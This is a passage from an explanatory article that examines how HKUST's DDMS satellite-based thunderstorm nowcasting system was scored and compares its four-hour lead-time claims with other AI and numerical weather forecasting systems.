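Dai and his colleagues tested DDMS on satellite images from May to August of 2022 and 2023. They compared the storm clouds forecast by DDMS and several existing methods with those in the images the satellite later recorded. Most public accounts give the result as a percentage improvement, which depends heavily on the method DDMS is compared with and on how precisely a forecast has to locate a storm.

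### Scoring a map of storms

A pixel with a storm in both the forecast and the later image is a hit. A pixel with a storm only in the later image is a miss, and one with a storm only in the forecast is a false alarm. If $H$, $M$ and $F$ are the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, the usual scores are

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{H}{H+M}, \qquad \text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{F}{H+F}, \qquad \text{CSI} = \frac{H}{H+M+F}.$$

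Suppose 100 pixels contain a storm, and the forecast marks 50 of them along with 35 pixels where no storm occurs. The detection rate is 50/100, or 0.50, the false alarm ratio is 35/85, or 0.41, and the CSI is 50/135, or 0.37.

None of these scores counts pixels that are free of storms in both maps. If storms cover 5% of a map, a forecast of no storms anywhere is right for 95% of the pixels. The forecast in the example is far more useful, but it is right for only 95.8%. So when HKUST writes that DDMS improved "accuracy", it almost certainly means CSI or a similar score. A forecast of storms everywhere would catch every storm, but with storms on 5% of the map its CSI would be only 0.05.

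The CSI falls when storms are rare, even if the method is just as good at telling storm pixels from the rest. The forecast in the example detects half of the storm pixels and wrongly marks about 1.8% of the others. With the same two rates on a day when storms cover 1% of the map, 10,000 pixels would contain 50 hits, 50 misses and about 182 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.18, half the score in the example. CSI scores from different months or regions are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare methods on the same storms.

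### What the monthly scores mean to a forecaster

The supplement to the June 2025 version of *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* gives scores for each test month, for forecasts that used the weaker corrections at longer lead times. The CSI ranges from 0.27 to 0.40, the detection rate from 0.37 to 0.51 and the false alarm ratio from 0.40 to 0.58. The scores in the example above are therefore close to those of one of the system's better months.

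In most months, DDMS missed more than half of the storm pixels, and about half of the pixels it marked had no storm. A wrong pixel is a much smaller mistake than a wrong storm, however. Suppose a forecast gets the size and shape of a square storm 40 kilometers wide exactly right but places it 20 kilometers too far east. Half of the storm's pixels are hits and half are misses, and there are as many false alarms as misses, so the CSI is 0.33. A forecast that places half of the storms perfectly and the other half in the wrong province has the same detection rate, false alarm ratio and CSI.

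The first forecast would be very useful to someone who has to warn a district several hours ahead, while the second would produce many pointless warnings. Pixel scores don't show this difference, which is a good reason to measure accuracy over larger areas as well.

The monthly figures are probably also averages of separate scores, for instance one for each of the 16 forecast images. A detection rate of 0.51 and a false alarm ratio of 0.40, the best values in the supplement, together give a CSI of only 0.38, but the highest monthly CSI is 0.40. This can't happen if the team added up all the pixels in a month and calculated each score once. It can easily happen with averages, as in this made-up case:

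| | Detection rate | False alarm ratio | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Last image | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Every method does best in the first images, when most of the existing cloud has barely moved, so the CSI at four hours must be well below the average of 0.40. That average can include a very good forecast for the next 15 minutes and a weak one for four hours ahead.

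HKUST calls the forecasts for hours two to four "reliable", and Meteorological Technology International credits the system with "high reliability" over these hours. These descriptions are generous, because if about half of the marked pixels are wrong on average over the whole forecast, the share is presumably higher in its second half. A forecaster could reasonably use such a map to decide where to look more closely, or to put staff on standby, but closing an airport because of one storm on the four-hour map would be rash.

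DDMS also marks too little storm cloud overall. In the example, it marks 85 pixels as storm, compared with 100 observed. Dividing the detection rate by the share of marked pixels that are correct gives the ratio of forecast to observed storm area, which is 0.86 using the middles of the ranges in the supplement. The weaker corrections probably account for some of the shortfall, since they remove storms from the later images.

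### A smaller lead over a stronger baseline

The earlier version of the preprint compares DDMS with pySTEPS, the extrapolation library, and with NowcastNet, an AI system built to forecast rain from radar. Against these two it reports gains of 17 to 23% in CSI. The June 2025 version has four baselines, among them PredRNN-v2, the recurrent network with two memories, and the lead over that network is much smaller. HKUST later published two further figures:

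| Compared with | Block size used for scoring | Gain of DDMS |
|---|---|---|
| PredRNN-v2 | 4 km | About 2 to 7%, in seven months |
| PredRNN-v2 | 8 km | 0.1 to 9% |
| PredRNN-v2 | 16 km | 5 to 12% |
| "Existing systems" (HKUST) | 48 km | Over 15% |
| Not named (HKUST, hours two to four) | Not stated | 3 to 16%, average 8.26% |

The text lists gains at four kilometers for only seven of the eight test months. It lists none for August 2023, when PredRNN-v2 may well have matched or beaten DDMS at that scale.

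All of these gains are relative. A CSI of 0.370 is 5% better than one of 0.352, though the difference is only 0.018. In the example with 100 storm pixels, a method that produces the same 35 false alarms but detects about 48 storm pixels instead of 50 has a CSI 5% lower. So the typical lead over PredRNN-v2 at the finest scale means detecting two or three more storm pixels in every hundred, and a lead of 17 to 23% means detecting seven to nine more.

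The 15% gain in accuracy is relative to the baseline's score, so it doesn't show how good the forecasts are without that score. If the baseline has a CSI of 0.32, for example, a 15% gain raises it to 0.37, rather than adding 15 percentage points. Scores at 48 kilometers should be higher than these, for reasons explained below.

The two sets of comparisons also suggest roughly where the improvement comes from. If DDMS has a CSI of 0.37, the middle of each range gives a CSI of about 0.31 for pySTEPS and NowcastNet and about 0.35 for PredRNN-v2, a recurrent network without a diffusion model. If the two versions of the preprint are comparable, PredRNN-v2 achieves roughly three quarters of DDMS's lead over pySTEPS and NowcastNet at the scale of single pixels. The diffusion model and the rest of the DDMS design would account for the remaining quarter.

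Part of the larger lead may be because the older tools are poorly suited to the task. pySTEPS is designed mainly for rain fields, which are zero over most of the map and change sharply at the edges, whereas a brightness temperature map has a value everywhere. NowcastNet was also used on a kind of image it wasn't designed for. PredRNN-v2 is a general method for predicting video and doesn't have this disadvantage, so it provides the fairest of the three comparisons.

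DDMS's lead over PredRNN-v2 is small but probably real. At 8 and 16 kilometers, DDMS did better in every month. If the two methods were equally good and the months independent, it would win all eight about once in 256 tries. But the 0.1% gain in one month at 8 kilometers is effectively a tie, and a gain of a few percent can depend on how much effort a team puts into tuning each method. Researchers usually know their own system best and spend the most time on it.

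### The figures from HKUST

HKUST claims "Boosting Accuracy by Over 15%" in the subtitle of its DDMS announcement. It compares DDMS with "existing systems" but doesn't say which ones the 15% refers to. The only other methods it names are NowcastNet, PredRNN-v2 and pySTEPS, in the caption to a picture of one storm.

PredRNN-v2 is a plausible baseline for both figures, though this is only an inference from their sizes. Gains over this network rise from at most 7% for single pixels to as much as 12% at 16 kilometers, so a gain of just over 15% at 48 kilometers would continue the trend. If the baseline were pySTEPS, the expected gain at 48 kilometers would be much more than 15%, because the earlier version's gain over pySTEPS was already at least 17%. The average of 8.26% for hours two to four is also much closer to the gains over PredRNN-v2 than to those over the other baselines.

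If the headline is correct, the 15% gain is more impressive than the same gain over plain extrapolation would be, because PredRNN-v2 is hard to beat. But PredRNN-v2 is also an experimental network, and weather services don't generally issue thunderstorm warnings from it. The phrase "existing systems" can therefore give the impression that the maps forecasters now receive are 15% worse than DDMS's.

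The Standard also reports a gain of about 8% for hours two to four. Rounding to a whole number is better than giving two decimal places, because individual gains range from 3 to 16% and a slightly different choice of storms could easily move the average by a whole percentage point.

HKUST says that in these later hours DDMS "excels precisely where conventional models fail most". However, a relative gain tends to grow with lead time because the baseline's score falls, even if the better method's absolute lead stays the same. For example, if one method scores 0.02 higher than another at every lead time, its relative gain is 3% when the weaker method scores 0.60 and 10% when the weaker method's score falls to 0.20. Judging whether DDMS is especially strong at long lead times therefore requires the difference in CSI at each lead time as well as the ratio.

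The diffusion model should still have a real advantage in the later hours, because that is when a recurrent network's forecasts are blurriest and there is the most detail to restore.

### Why the lead grows at 48 kilometers

The 48 kilometers in the headline is the width of the squares in which the team counted storms. Each square is 12 pixels across and nominally covers 2,304 square kilometers. The Standard misreported the figure as 48 square kilometers, the area of three pixels, which would make the result seem about 48 times as precise as it is. HKUST also writes of a "resolution of 48 kilometers", which could be misread as the pixel size of the forecast images. Their pixels are always four kilometers wide, and only the scoring uses larger squares.

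If the images keep the camera's own grid, the squares cover even more ground. A square of 12 by 12 pixels would cover about 2,700 square kilometers near Hong Kong, roughly two and a half times the territory's area, and would measure about 50 by 76 kilometers near Beijing.

A common way to score forecasts at a larger scale is to divide the map into blocks and count a block as stormy if it contains at least one storm pixel. Hits, misses and false alarms are then counted per block. This changes the scores most for small storms that a method forecasts sharply but slightly in the wrong place.

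Consider a square storm three pixels wide, or 12 kilometers, and a forecast that puts it 12 kilometers too far east. The forecast and observed storms are side by side and share no pixel. One method draws this misplaced storm, while another blurs its forecast so much that the storm disappears. The table gives the CSI for each, averaged over all the ways the storm can lie relative to the edges of the blocks:

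| Width of a block | Sharp forecast, 12 km off | Blurred forecast, no storm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km (one pixel) | 0 | 0 |
| 8 km | 0.14 | 0 |
| 16 km | 0.33 | 0 |
| 48 km | 0.65 | 0 |

With 48-kilometer blocks, the forecast and observed storms usually fall into the same block and count as a hit, unless a boundary runs between them or through one of them. Larger blocks don't improve the blurred forecast's score because it contains no storm to match the observed one.

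When the forecast is scored pixel by pixel, a method that draws the small storm in the wrong place scores lower than one that leaves it out. Suppose the storm makes up nine of the 50 missed pixels in the earlier example. Drawing it in the wrong place leaves those nine misses and adds nine false alarms, so the CSI drops from 50/135 (0.37) to 50/144 (0.35). Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the method is penalized once for missing the storm and again for putting it somewhere else. This explains how DDMS can produce much more realistic maps than PredRNN-v2 but score only slightly higher at four kilometers. To score higher at all, DDMS must put enough of its restored storms in the right place to make up for the ones it misplaces.

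The growing gain therefore fits the system's design well. The arithmetic effect that inflates percentages at long lead times doesn't explain it, because larger blocks raise the scores of all reasonable methods. The absolute gain would also grow, since 5% of 0.35 is less than 0.02, while 15% of a hypothetical 0.60 is 0.09.

However, high scores are also easier to get with large blocks. If storms cover 5% of a region's pixels but 60% of its 48-kilometer blocks contain at least one storm pixel, a forecast that marks every block as stormy has a CSI of 0.60. A good score at this scale is only meaningful if it is clearly higher than that of such a crude forecast. Stray pixels also matter more. On a quiet day, a single false storm pixel can turn a block of 144 pixels into a false alarm, whereas on a stormy day it will probably fall in a block that contains a real storm.

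A scale of 48 kilometers is sensible for a forecast several hours ahead, since forecasters can hope to know only roughly where a cluster of storms will be. A regional emergency office can use a forecast that is right to within 50 kilometers to position pumps and rescue crews. But a correct forecast for a 48-kilometer block may not tell a person in Hong Kong whether it will storm there or across the border in Shenzhen. At a resolution of four kilometers, the lead of DDMS over PredRNN-v2 was a single-digit percentage, so it would be wrong to say that DDMS is 15% more accurate at that scale.

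### Two storms in detail

*Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* also shows forecasts for two storms, one over South China on June 16, 2022, and one over Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei on July 29, 2023. Both dates fall in the test months, so the training data did not include these storms.

In the second, better-known event, the remains of Typhoon Doksuri fed extreme rain in the north for several days. According to HKUST's caption for a figure of this case, NowcastNet, PredRNN-v2 and pySTEPS could not give accurate predictions four hours ahead, and DDMS was more accurate.

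A figure like this shows what kind of mistake each method makes, which a CSI score does not show. An extrapolation method can carry an old storm too far, and a network that blurs its forecasts can lose the storm altogether. A forecaster can compare the maps and judge whether one of them would have led to a better decision. The two events are also fairly different, with one in the humid south during its early-summer rainy season and the other in the north under the influence of a typhoon.

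But two cases can't show how often DDMS does better, especially when the people who built the system choose them. The eight test months contain 984 separate six-hour periods. If two methods were equally good overall, but the difference in their CSI varied randomly from period to period with a standard deviation of 0.05, each would beat the other by about 0.16 in its best period. A map of that period would make the method look clearly better.

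There is no sign that the team searched for its luckiest cases. Both events were important enough to be natural choices, and the monthly scores are consistent with them. It would still be fairer to choose cases by a rule fixed in advance, such as the day with the largest storm area in each month, and show all eight days. Because DDMS is a diffusion model, a single run may place a storm well by chance, so showing several runs for the same event would also help.

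The Doksuri case is probably easier to forecast in one respect than an ordinary summer afternoon, because the remains of a typhoon are large, well organized and last for days, so a method can work from a cloud system that already exists. The hardest task in this kind of forecasting is predicting isolated storms in air that is still clear. The region around Beijing and Tianjin is also only about 1% of the 20 million square kilometers that DDMS covers, so a forecast could be good there and bad elsewhere.

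### Scoring clouds against clouds

The most serious limitation of the test is that it never checks the forecasts against independent observations of thunderstorms. The system's own cloud detector finds the storms in the forecast images, and the same kind of detector produces the reference map from the images the satellite later recorded. A pixel counts as a hit if the detector marks it in both images, regardless of whether there was rain or lightning there.

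Checking the forecasts against the detector's satellite-based maps has practical advantages. The satellite observes the whole forecast area in the same way, including places without radar. The detector's maps also have the same pixels and times as the forecasts, so the team doesn't have to allow for the distance between a cold cloud top and the rain beneath it. The comparison is a good test of whether DDMS predicts clouds correctly.

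This test is too lenient on thunderstorm forecasts. If the detector mistakes a thick sheet of old ice cloud for a storm, and DDMS correctly predicts that the sheet will still be there in an hour, the sheet's pixels count as hits. These sheets are among the easiest things to forecast because they change slowly.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a fifth of the 100 pixels that the detector marks in the observed image are harmless ice cloud, and the detector overlooks another 20 pixels of real storm. If a fifth of the 50 hits are also ice cloud, only 40 are real. The other 45 marked pixels in the forecast are false alarms, and 60 of the 100 real storm pixels are misses. The CSI then falls from 0.37 to 40/145, or 0.28. The one-fifth share is invented, and the true share could be smaller or larger.

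An error of this kind lowers the scores of all the methods, so it affects the comparison between them less. It could even hide part of DDMS's advantage. A network that produces blurry forecasts predicts large, smooth ice sheets well, and if these count as storms, its score includes hits where there was no storm.

The procedure also favors DDMS because the detector was trained on real satellite images, in which storm tops are cold and have sharp edges. DDMS produces images of this type, whereas PredRNN-v2 tends to show a considerable risk of a storm as a mid-level cloud. The detector will probably not count that cloud as a storm, even though it reflects a real risk.

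PredRNN-v2 might score noticeably better with a detector that accepts warmer and smoother clouds because, as the ensemble example showed, marking every pixel with a considerable risk can give a higher CSI than a single run of a diffusion model. Researchers could train such a detector for each method on its own forecasts from the training years and then repeat the test. Without this adjustment, some of the difference in CSI may only mean that the detector suits one method's images better. The result would still matter to a weather service that wants to use a ready-made detector, but it would be weaker evidence of which network predicts storms better.

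Lightning would be the obvious independent check, because all thunderstorms produce it. Researchers elsewhere already use lightning detections to train and score satellite-based forecasts. FengYun-4A carried a lightning imager that covered China during the northern summer, the season of the DDMS test. A satellite sensor misses some flashes and doesn't detect them equally well across the forecast area, so scores against it would need some allowance for distance. They would still show how many of the clouds on the DDMS maps are thunderstorms, which the present scores don't. Researchers could also use rain gauges and radar to check the forecasts against heavy rain over land, which matters more for floods.

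### The missing comparison with weather models

The abstract of *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* states that AI methods for forecasting convection already surpass "physics-based numerical weather prediction and other conventional approaches". Neither the earlier version of the paper nor the June 2025 version tests DDMS against a numerical weather prediction model. The reasoning seems to be that AI methods are better than these models and DDMS is better than other AI methods, so DDMS is also better than these models.

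That chain of reasoning is weak for the third and fourth hours, which matter most here. Numerical weather prediction is at its greatest disadvantage near the start of a forecast, and by those later hours a good regional model that is restarted every hour may be a stronger competitor than pySTEPS. Many weather services therefore blend the two, giving the numerical model more weight at longer lead times. Such a blend would be the most realistic baseline for DDMS.

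HKUST's announcement reports that DDMS is a 15% improvement over "existing systems". Because the announcement first discusses the weaknesses of numerical weather prediction (NWP) at some length, a reader would naturally assume that NWP is one of those systems, and could easily overlook the lack of a comparison with it.

Comparing DDMS with a regional weather model would take some work but is feasible. The weather model calculates temperature and cloud at every height, and standard software can convert these into the infrared image that a satellite would record. The team could then run the same detector on the simulated images. The comparison would also have to account for preparation time, since a numerical forecast that takes an hour or more to prepare reaches the forecaster later than one from DDMS.

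### Seasons and outside checks

The tests of DDMS cover only May to August, so they leave out winter and the thunderstorms of March and April, which can bring large hail to southern China.

Scores would almost certainly be lower in winter. Storms are rarer then, and the earlier calculation showed that a drop in storm cover from 5% to 1% can halve the CSI by itself. The detector might also mark cold, layered snow clouds as convective. Lower winter scores may not matter much for the system's main purpose, since few people need thunderstorm forecasts for Beijing in January. The lack of testing outside summer matters more in the southern part of the forecast area, where storms come at different times of year. In central Vietnam, for example, the worst floods usually come in October and November, which are also outside the test period.

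Two summers are also a small sample of weather. They contain many thousands of storm cells, but only a few typhoons and a few long spells of monsoon rain, and the storms within one spell have much in common. A third summer with different wind patterns could shift the monthly gains by more than one would expect from the spread between these eight months.

Outside researchers can now check some of these results. In the June 2025 version, the team promised to release code, trained weights and test data "soon", and it has since released the network with a link to the code. The FengYun-4A archive includes the autumn and winter after each of the two test summers. Anyone with access to the archive could run DDMS on those months, which were not used to train the network, and score the forecasts against lightning or rain instead of the output of DDMS's own detector.

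## Other systems with similar lead times, and the claim to be first

DDMS has some claim to be first, but only for a specific kind of forecast. HKUST calls it "the world's first AI system capable of forecasting thunderstorm development four hours ahead", and Dai and his colleagues use the words "for the first time" in *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*. The China Meteorological Administration makes the safer claim that the system extended the effective lead time to four hours. In 2023, Google had an AI system that forecast rain 24 hours ahead, and several groups have since forecast satellite images or radar echoes for six hours or more.

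### How two hours became the limit

The DDMS paper gives a range of 20 minutes to two hours for methods that use satellite data, alone or combined with other data, which is about right. The FengYun-4A detector gives 17 to 40 minutes of warning. Afzali Gorooh and colleagues list a 2020 network that forecast cloud cover 90 minutes ahead from Meteosat images and a 2021 network that forecast thunderstorms up to two hours ahead from Himawari-8 images.

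But Dai and his colleagues also credit two radar systems, DGMR with a lead time of 90 minutes and NowcastNet with one of three hours. Compared with NowcastNet, DDMS adds one hour of lead time, not two.

The qualification about satellite data then disappeared. HKUST wrote that accurate forecasts of thunderstorms and rainstorms in general are "often limited to" 20 minutes to two hours. Zhou's Reuters article gave this as the range of forecasts "now", and Wu changed it to a "current maximum of two hours". A reader of the China Daily article would conclude that DDMS doubled the range of all storm forecasts.

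Two hours is a fair limit for simple extrapolation. Lee and colleagues write that the Hong Kong Observatory's extrapolation system, in use since 1999, performs reasonably well for one to two hours. The limit for AI methods was already higher. In *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model*, posted nearly a year before HKUST's announcement, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at HKUST, wrote that forecasts from satellite or radar data "rarely exceed six hours".

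### DGMR and NowcastNet

Ravuri and colleagues developed DGMR (Deep Generative Model of Radar) at the AI company DeepMind, the Met Office (Britain's weather service) and the University of Exeter. It takes four radar images covering the last 20 minutes and generates 18 more at five-minute intervals, covering the next 90 minutes, with pixels one kilometer wide. It is a generative adversarial network with two critics, one to detect blurry or unrealistic rain in single images and one to detect unnatural jumps between images. The critics alone gave forecasts no more accurate than assuming that the rain would stay where it was, so the training objective also includes a term that keeps the average of several generated forecasts close to the observed rain.

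The team trained DGMR on British radar data from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. In a blind comparison, 56 Met Office meteorologists ranked its forecasts against those of pySTEPS and another neural network. DGMR was their first choice in 89% of cases with rain above five millimeters an hour. 93% preferred it for one difficult storm over Scotland, although two common scores showed no comparable difference.

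A group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing introduced NowcastNet in 2023. It deals directly with the term that extrapolation leaves out. One network estimates both the velocity $\mathbf{u}$ of the rain and its growth or decay $S$, and then moves the rain forward step by step:

$$R_{t+1}(\mathbf{x}) = R_t(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{u}) + S_t(\mathbf{x}).$$

NowcastNet uses a second, generative network to add fine detail. It covers regions about 2,000 kilometers wide, roughly a fifth of the area DDMS covers. In its developers' test, 62 Chinese meteorologists ranked it first in 71% of cases.

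NowcastNet can run for longer than three hours because a program can feed its forecasts back in as input, which shows that a system's stated lead time is partly its designers' choice. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes such a run over the southern Great Plains of the United States, in which the rain bands drifted and faded after about six hours. The run was meant to compare NowcastNet with a generator of complete storm scenarios, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the forecasts were at four hours.

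The DDMS team also extended NowcastNet to forecast satellite images four hours ahead, as a baseline for comparison. It did the same with PredRNN-v2, a network from 2021, which scored only a few percent lower than DDMS at the finest scale. This makes the claim to be first harder to defend, because any threshold that counts DDMS as "capable" of four-hour forecasts but excludes PredRNN-v2 must fall between their two scores. HKUST's evidence that the older networks fail at four hours comes from a single storm.

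### Satellite systems that reach further ahead

SATcast, by Chen and colleagues at HKUST, Fudan University and the Hong Kong Observatory, is the system closest to DDMS in its data. It also uses channel 12 of FengYun-4A and a diffusion model. It takes the past eight hourly images as input, along with 13 weather variables, such as humidity and air pressure, from FuXi, a global AI weather model. One network generates the first four hours, and a second, fine-tuned from the first, generates hours five to eight. To reach 24 hours, the system feeds its own forecasts back in as input.

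On images from September to December 2022, SATcast did better than pySTEPS, two other neural networks and persistence, the assumption that the clouds will not change. Chen and colleagues published the journal version in 2026. But SATcast gives up much of the detail to forecast so far ahead. Its grid cells are a quarter of a degree wide, so each covers as much ground as about 33 DDMS pixels. It also produces only one image per hour, so an ordinary storm cell could form and dissipate between two images.

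Chen and colleagues also trained a version without the FuXi data, which performed well for three hours and then deteriorated rapidly. In another test, they scrambled one kind of input at a time. Scrambling the satellite images increased the error far more than scrambling the FuXi data in the first three hours, but by the eighth hour the FuXi data mattered more. DDMS has no such data, and its fourth hour is when satellite images alone stopped being enough for SATcast. A finer grid and more frequent images may extend that limit somewhat, but they don't show the winds and moisture that will produce the next storms.

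The model of Afzali Gorooh and colleagues, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, produces forecasts even more like those of DDMS. It forecasts infrared images at the same wavelength and the same 15-minute intervals, but with slightly smaller pixels of three kilometers and up to six hours ahead instead of four. It uses images from a European Meteosat satellite over the Indian Ocean. The diffusion model generates all 24 future images together instead of correcting a first forecast. Generating them together keeps errors from building up from image to image. The network has about 520 million weights, roughly six times the estimate for DDMS.

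The Scripps team tested the model on data from July to September 2022 over the United Arab Emirates, where cloud-seeding planners need to know how cloud tops will develop. The test area is about 630,000 square kilometers, 3% of the area DDMS covers. Each forecast is the average of nine runs, which usually lowers the temperature error but blurs small storms. The model doesn't mark storm clouds.

The chipmaker NVIDIA published Stormscope in the same week as HKUST's announcement. *Learning Accurate Storm-Scale Evolution from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a family of diffusion models for the contiguous United States. The models forecast radar echoes and images in eight satellite channels at 10-minute intervals, with pixels six kilometers wide. For the first two hours, Stormscope uses only satellite and radar observations. A version that forecasts up to 12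 hours ahead also uses a map of the large-scale pressure pattern about five and a half kilometers up.

Unlike DDMS, Stormscope has been tested against a good regional weather model. Pathak and colleagues ran 360 forecasts from 2024 and compared them with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, an American model that starts a new forecast every hour. For radar echoes of 20 and 30 dBZ, which correspond to only about 0.6 and 2.7 millimeters of rain an hour, Stormscope was better for the first three hours and competitive up to six. It was also better for cold clouds over the first three hours.

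Such forecasts are uncertain even for a large storm system. For example, Stormscope produced three forecasts from the same evening in May 2024, and only one showed the storms merged into a single large system after six hours, as happened in reality. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that the match could be a coincidence.

Smaller storms are even harder to forecast. In a case from March 2024, Stormscope correctly showed two storms growing over northern Kansas after one hour and a third appearing after two, but by then the forecast pattern matched the observed one less closely. Pathak and colleagues consider this consistent with chaotic variation at the scale of kilometers. DDMS can still be useful at four hours, because the cloud above a group of storms is larger and lasts longer than the heavy rain inside it. But DDMS is unlikely to place individual storms precisely that far ahead, since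 it uses only one infrared channel, and Stormscope's forecast was already less accurate at two hours with radar and eight satellite channels.

The Hong Kong Observatory also claims to be first. At the end of 2025, it launched forecasts for up to eight hours ahead on a website for weather services in Asia and the Pacific. The forecasts come from two AI models, based on the ResConvLSTM-GAN and Earthformer designs and trained on radar echoes estimated from satellite images. Lee and colleagues call these the world's first AI products to give the region's weather services forecasts of severe convective weather up to eight hours ahead.

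The Observatory's claim is about a service and HKUST's is about a capability, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But when HKUST announced DDMS, the Observatory's forecasts were already available in the same city and covered twice as many hours. Lee and colleagues give no scores for those forecasts, so their quality is unclear.

Other researchers were also targeting four-hour forecasts by then. *DYffCast*, a 2024 paper by Seal, Arcucci and colleagues, used a generative model to forecast satellite estimates of rain over South America up to four hours ahead.

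### Weather models for the same hours

The Warn-on-Forecast System, developed by the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, uses numerical weather prediction to forecast up to about six hours ahead. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* (2026) calls it perhaps the most widely used tool for predicting how convection will develop over the next few hours. The system runs 36 slightly different simulations of the atmosphere and adjusts them every 15 minutes toward new observations, including radar and satellite data. It uses 18 of the simulations to produce its forecasts.

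These frequent corrections address inaccurate starting data, the main weakness of weather models in the first hours. If radar shows a storm that only some simulations contain, the program shifts the whole set toward those simulations. Radar can't fully observe the wind and humidity around the storm, so the program adjusts them based on how they usually vary with the storm in the simulations. The spread among the 18 forecasts then gives a probability.

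Warn-on-Forecast takes a lot of computing, so it covers only a region about 900 kilometers wide, about 4% of the area DDMS covers. Forecasters move this region to wherever they expect severe weather. The system shows that storm forecasts can extend past two hours, but it isn't an AI system, so it doesn't refute HKUST's claim to be first. Dai and his colleagues mention Warn-on-Forecast in their paper.

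Other AI systems use numerical models. MetNet-3, which Google introduced in 2023, combines radar, satellite images and weather station data with a numerical forecast, and Chen and colleagues credit it with useful forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. It forecasts rain and other surface weather but doesn't identify thunderstorms. In the subtitle of its announcement, HKUST claims a first for "Severe Thunderstorms and Rainfall". The claim is wrong for rainfall, because MetNet-3 already forecast it and DDMS doesn't.

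*Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) presents StormCast, a diffusion model trained on the output of an American weather model instead of observations. It predicts many properties of the air, so it can represent some of the conditions that cause storms. But Pathak and colleagues point out that such systems take their starting data from the numerical model and therefore inherit its errors.

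### A larger map from a newer system

In August 2026, Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado described a system called DOP+ in *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space*. DOP+ covers about 100 million square kilometers, five times as much as DDMS. It forecasts satellite images at 10-minute intervals for the next six hours, with pixels 10 kilometers wide. Besides satellite images, the network receives hourly maps of wind, temperature and humidity on a coarse grid.

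Kimpara and colleagues tested DOP+ on four forecasts a day from June 13 to July 9, 2025. Its average temperature error was lower than a global numerical model's for about the first six hours. For the coldest clouds, which are associated with the tops of very strong storms, the numerical model was better after about four hours, even though its grid is too coarse to simulate individual storms. This makes the lack of a comparison between DDMS and a weather model a bigger problem, because a numerical model may be nearly as accurate by the third and fourth hours.

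The study also complicates the evidence from SATcast that satellite images aren't enough. Kimpara and colleagues trained the same network without the weather maps, and it was only slightly worse by most measures. It was better for the coldest clouds at longer lead times, perhaps because it tends to forecast stronger growth in large cold clouds. The test also gave the weather maps an unrealistic advantage, because they came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that, as Chen and colleagues note, becomes available about five days late. A forecaster would have to use predicted maps instead, which contain errors. Using satellite images alone may therefore hurt DDMS's forecasts less than the SATcast results suggest.

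### Why lead times can't be ranked

DOP+ could have at least three different lead times, all correct, depending on how its performance is judged. It retains the structure of convective clouds for two to three hours and beats the global numerical model for about six hours. In the infrared channels, it does better for eight hours than a forecast that uses each place's average over the test period.

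These are the main systems, with the lead time their developers state for each:

| System | What it forecasts | Pixel width | Interval | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGMR (2021) | Rain | 1 km | 5 min | 1.5 h |
| NowcastNet (2023) | Rain | 1 km | 10 min | 3 h |
| DDMS (2024) | Cloud temperature, storm clouds | 4 km | 15 min | 4 h |
| SATcast (2025) | Cloud temperature | About 28 km | 1 h | 24 h |
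| Observatory models (2025) | Estimated radar echoes | Not stated | Not stated | 8 h |
| Scripps model (2026) | Cloud temperature | 3 km | 15 min | 6 h |
| Stormscope (2026) | Satellite images, radar echoes | 6 km | 10 min | 12 h |
| DOP+ (2026) | Satellite images | 10 km | 10 min | 6 h |

Systems that forecast larger weather features tend to have longer lead times. A large cloud shield can last all day, while a single core of heavy rain may last 20 minutes. Ranking the systems by the last column would therefore mostly rank them by the size of what they forecast.

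The size of the area used for scoring matters as well. Pathak and colleagues and Kimpara and colleagues use the fractions skill score (FSS), which compares how much of a square window around each point is stormy in the forecast and in the observations. If these shares are $f$ and $o$, then

$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (f-o)^2}{\sum f^2 + \sum o^2}.$$

For a storm much smaller than the window, forecast at a distance $d$ from its true position along one side of the square, this works out to $1 - d/W$, where $W$ is the width of the window. Meteorologists often call a forecast of rare events useful if the score is above about 0.5, which means that the storm may be off by half the width of the window. If the error in its position grows by $v$ kilometers an hour, the forecast stays useful for

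$$\tau = \frac{W}{2v}.$$

With an error that grows by 10 kilometers an hour, the same forecast has these lead times:

| Width of the window | Where researchers used it | Useful lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km | Stormscope, light rain | 54 minutes |
| 42 km | Stormscope, moderate rain | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 440 km | DOP+, medium-sized weather systems | 22 hours |

Real forecasts also get the growth and decay of storms wrong, so they stop being useful sooner, especially in the last case. But the forecast itself is the same in every row.

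Thresholds have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues report a CSI of around 0.5 for SATcast even at its longer lead times, but they counted every grid cell colder than 240 K, which on a typical summer day includes cloud tops only about nine kilometers high. The monthly CSI of DDMS, averaged over just four hours, is between 0.27 and 0.40. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* cites a 2017 study in which an extrapolation method averaged 0.3 for rain only half an hour ahead. Large areas of moderately cold cloud on a coarse grid are much easier to predict than rain on a radar map, so the higher scores at longer lead times don't mean that forecasts improve the further ahead they look.

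Even systems with similar targets use different definitions. *Event-Guided Spatiotemporal Transformer with Conditional Diffusion Refinement for High-Intensity Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) presents an AI system for Dutch radar that forecasts up to three hours ahead and counts rain above 8 millimeters an hour as intense. By that standard, most of the rain in Stormscope's comparison with the American weather model wouldn't count as intense. *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction*, a review of 139 studies, concludes that differing thresholds and window sizes limit comparisons between papers.

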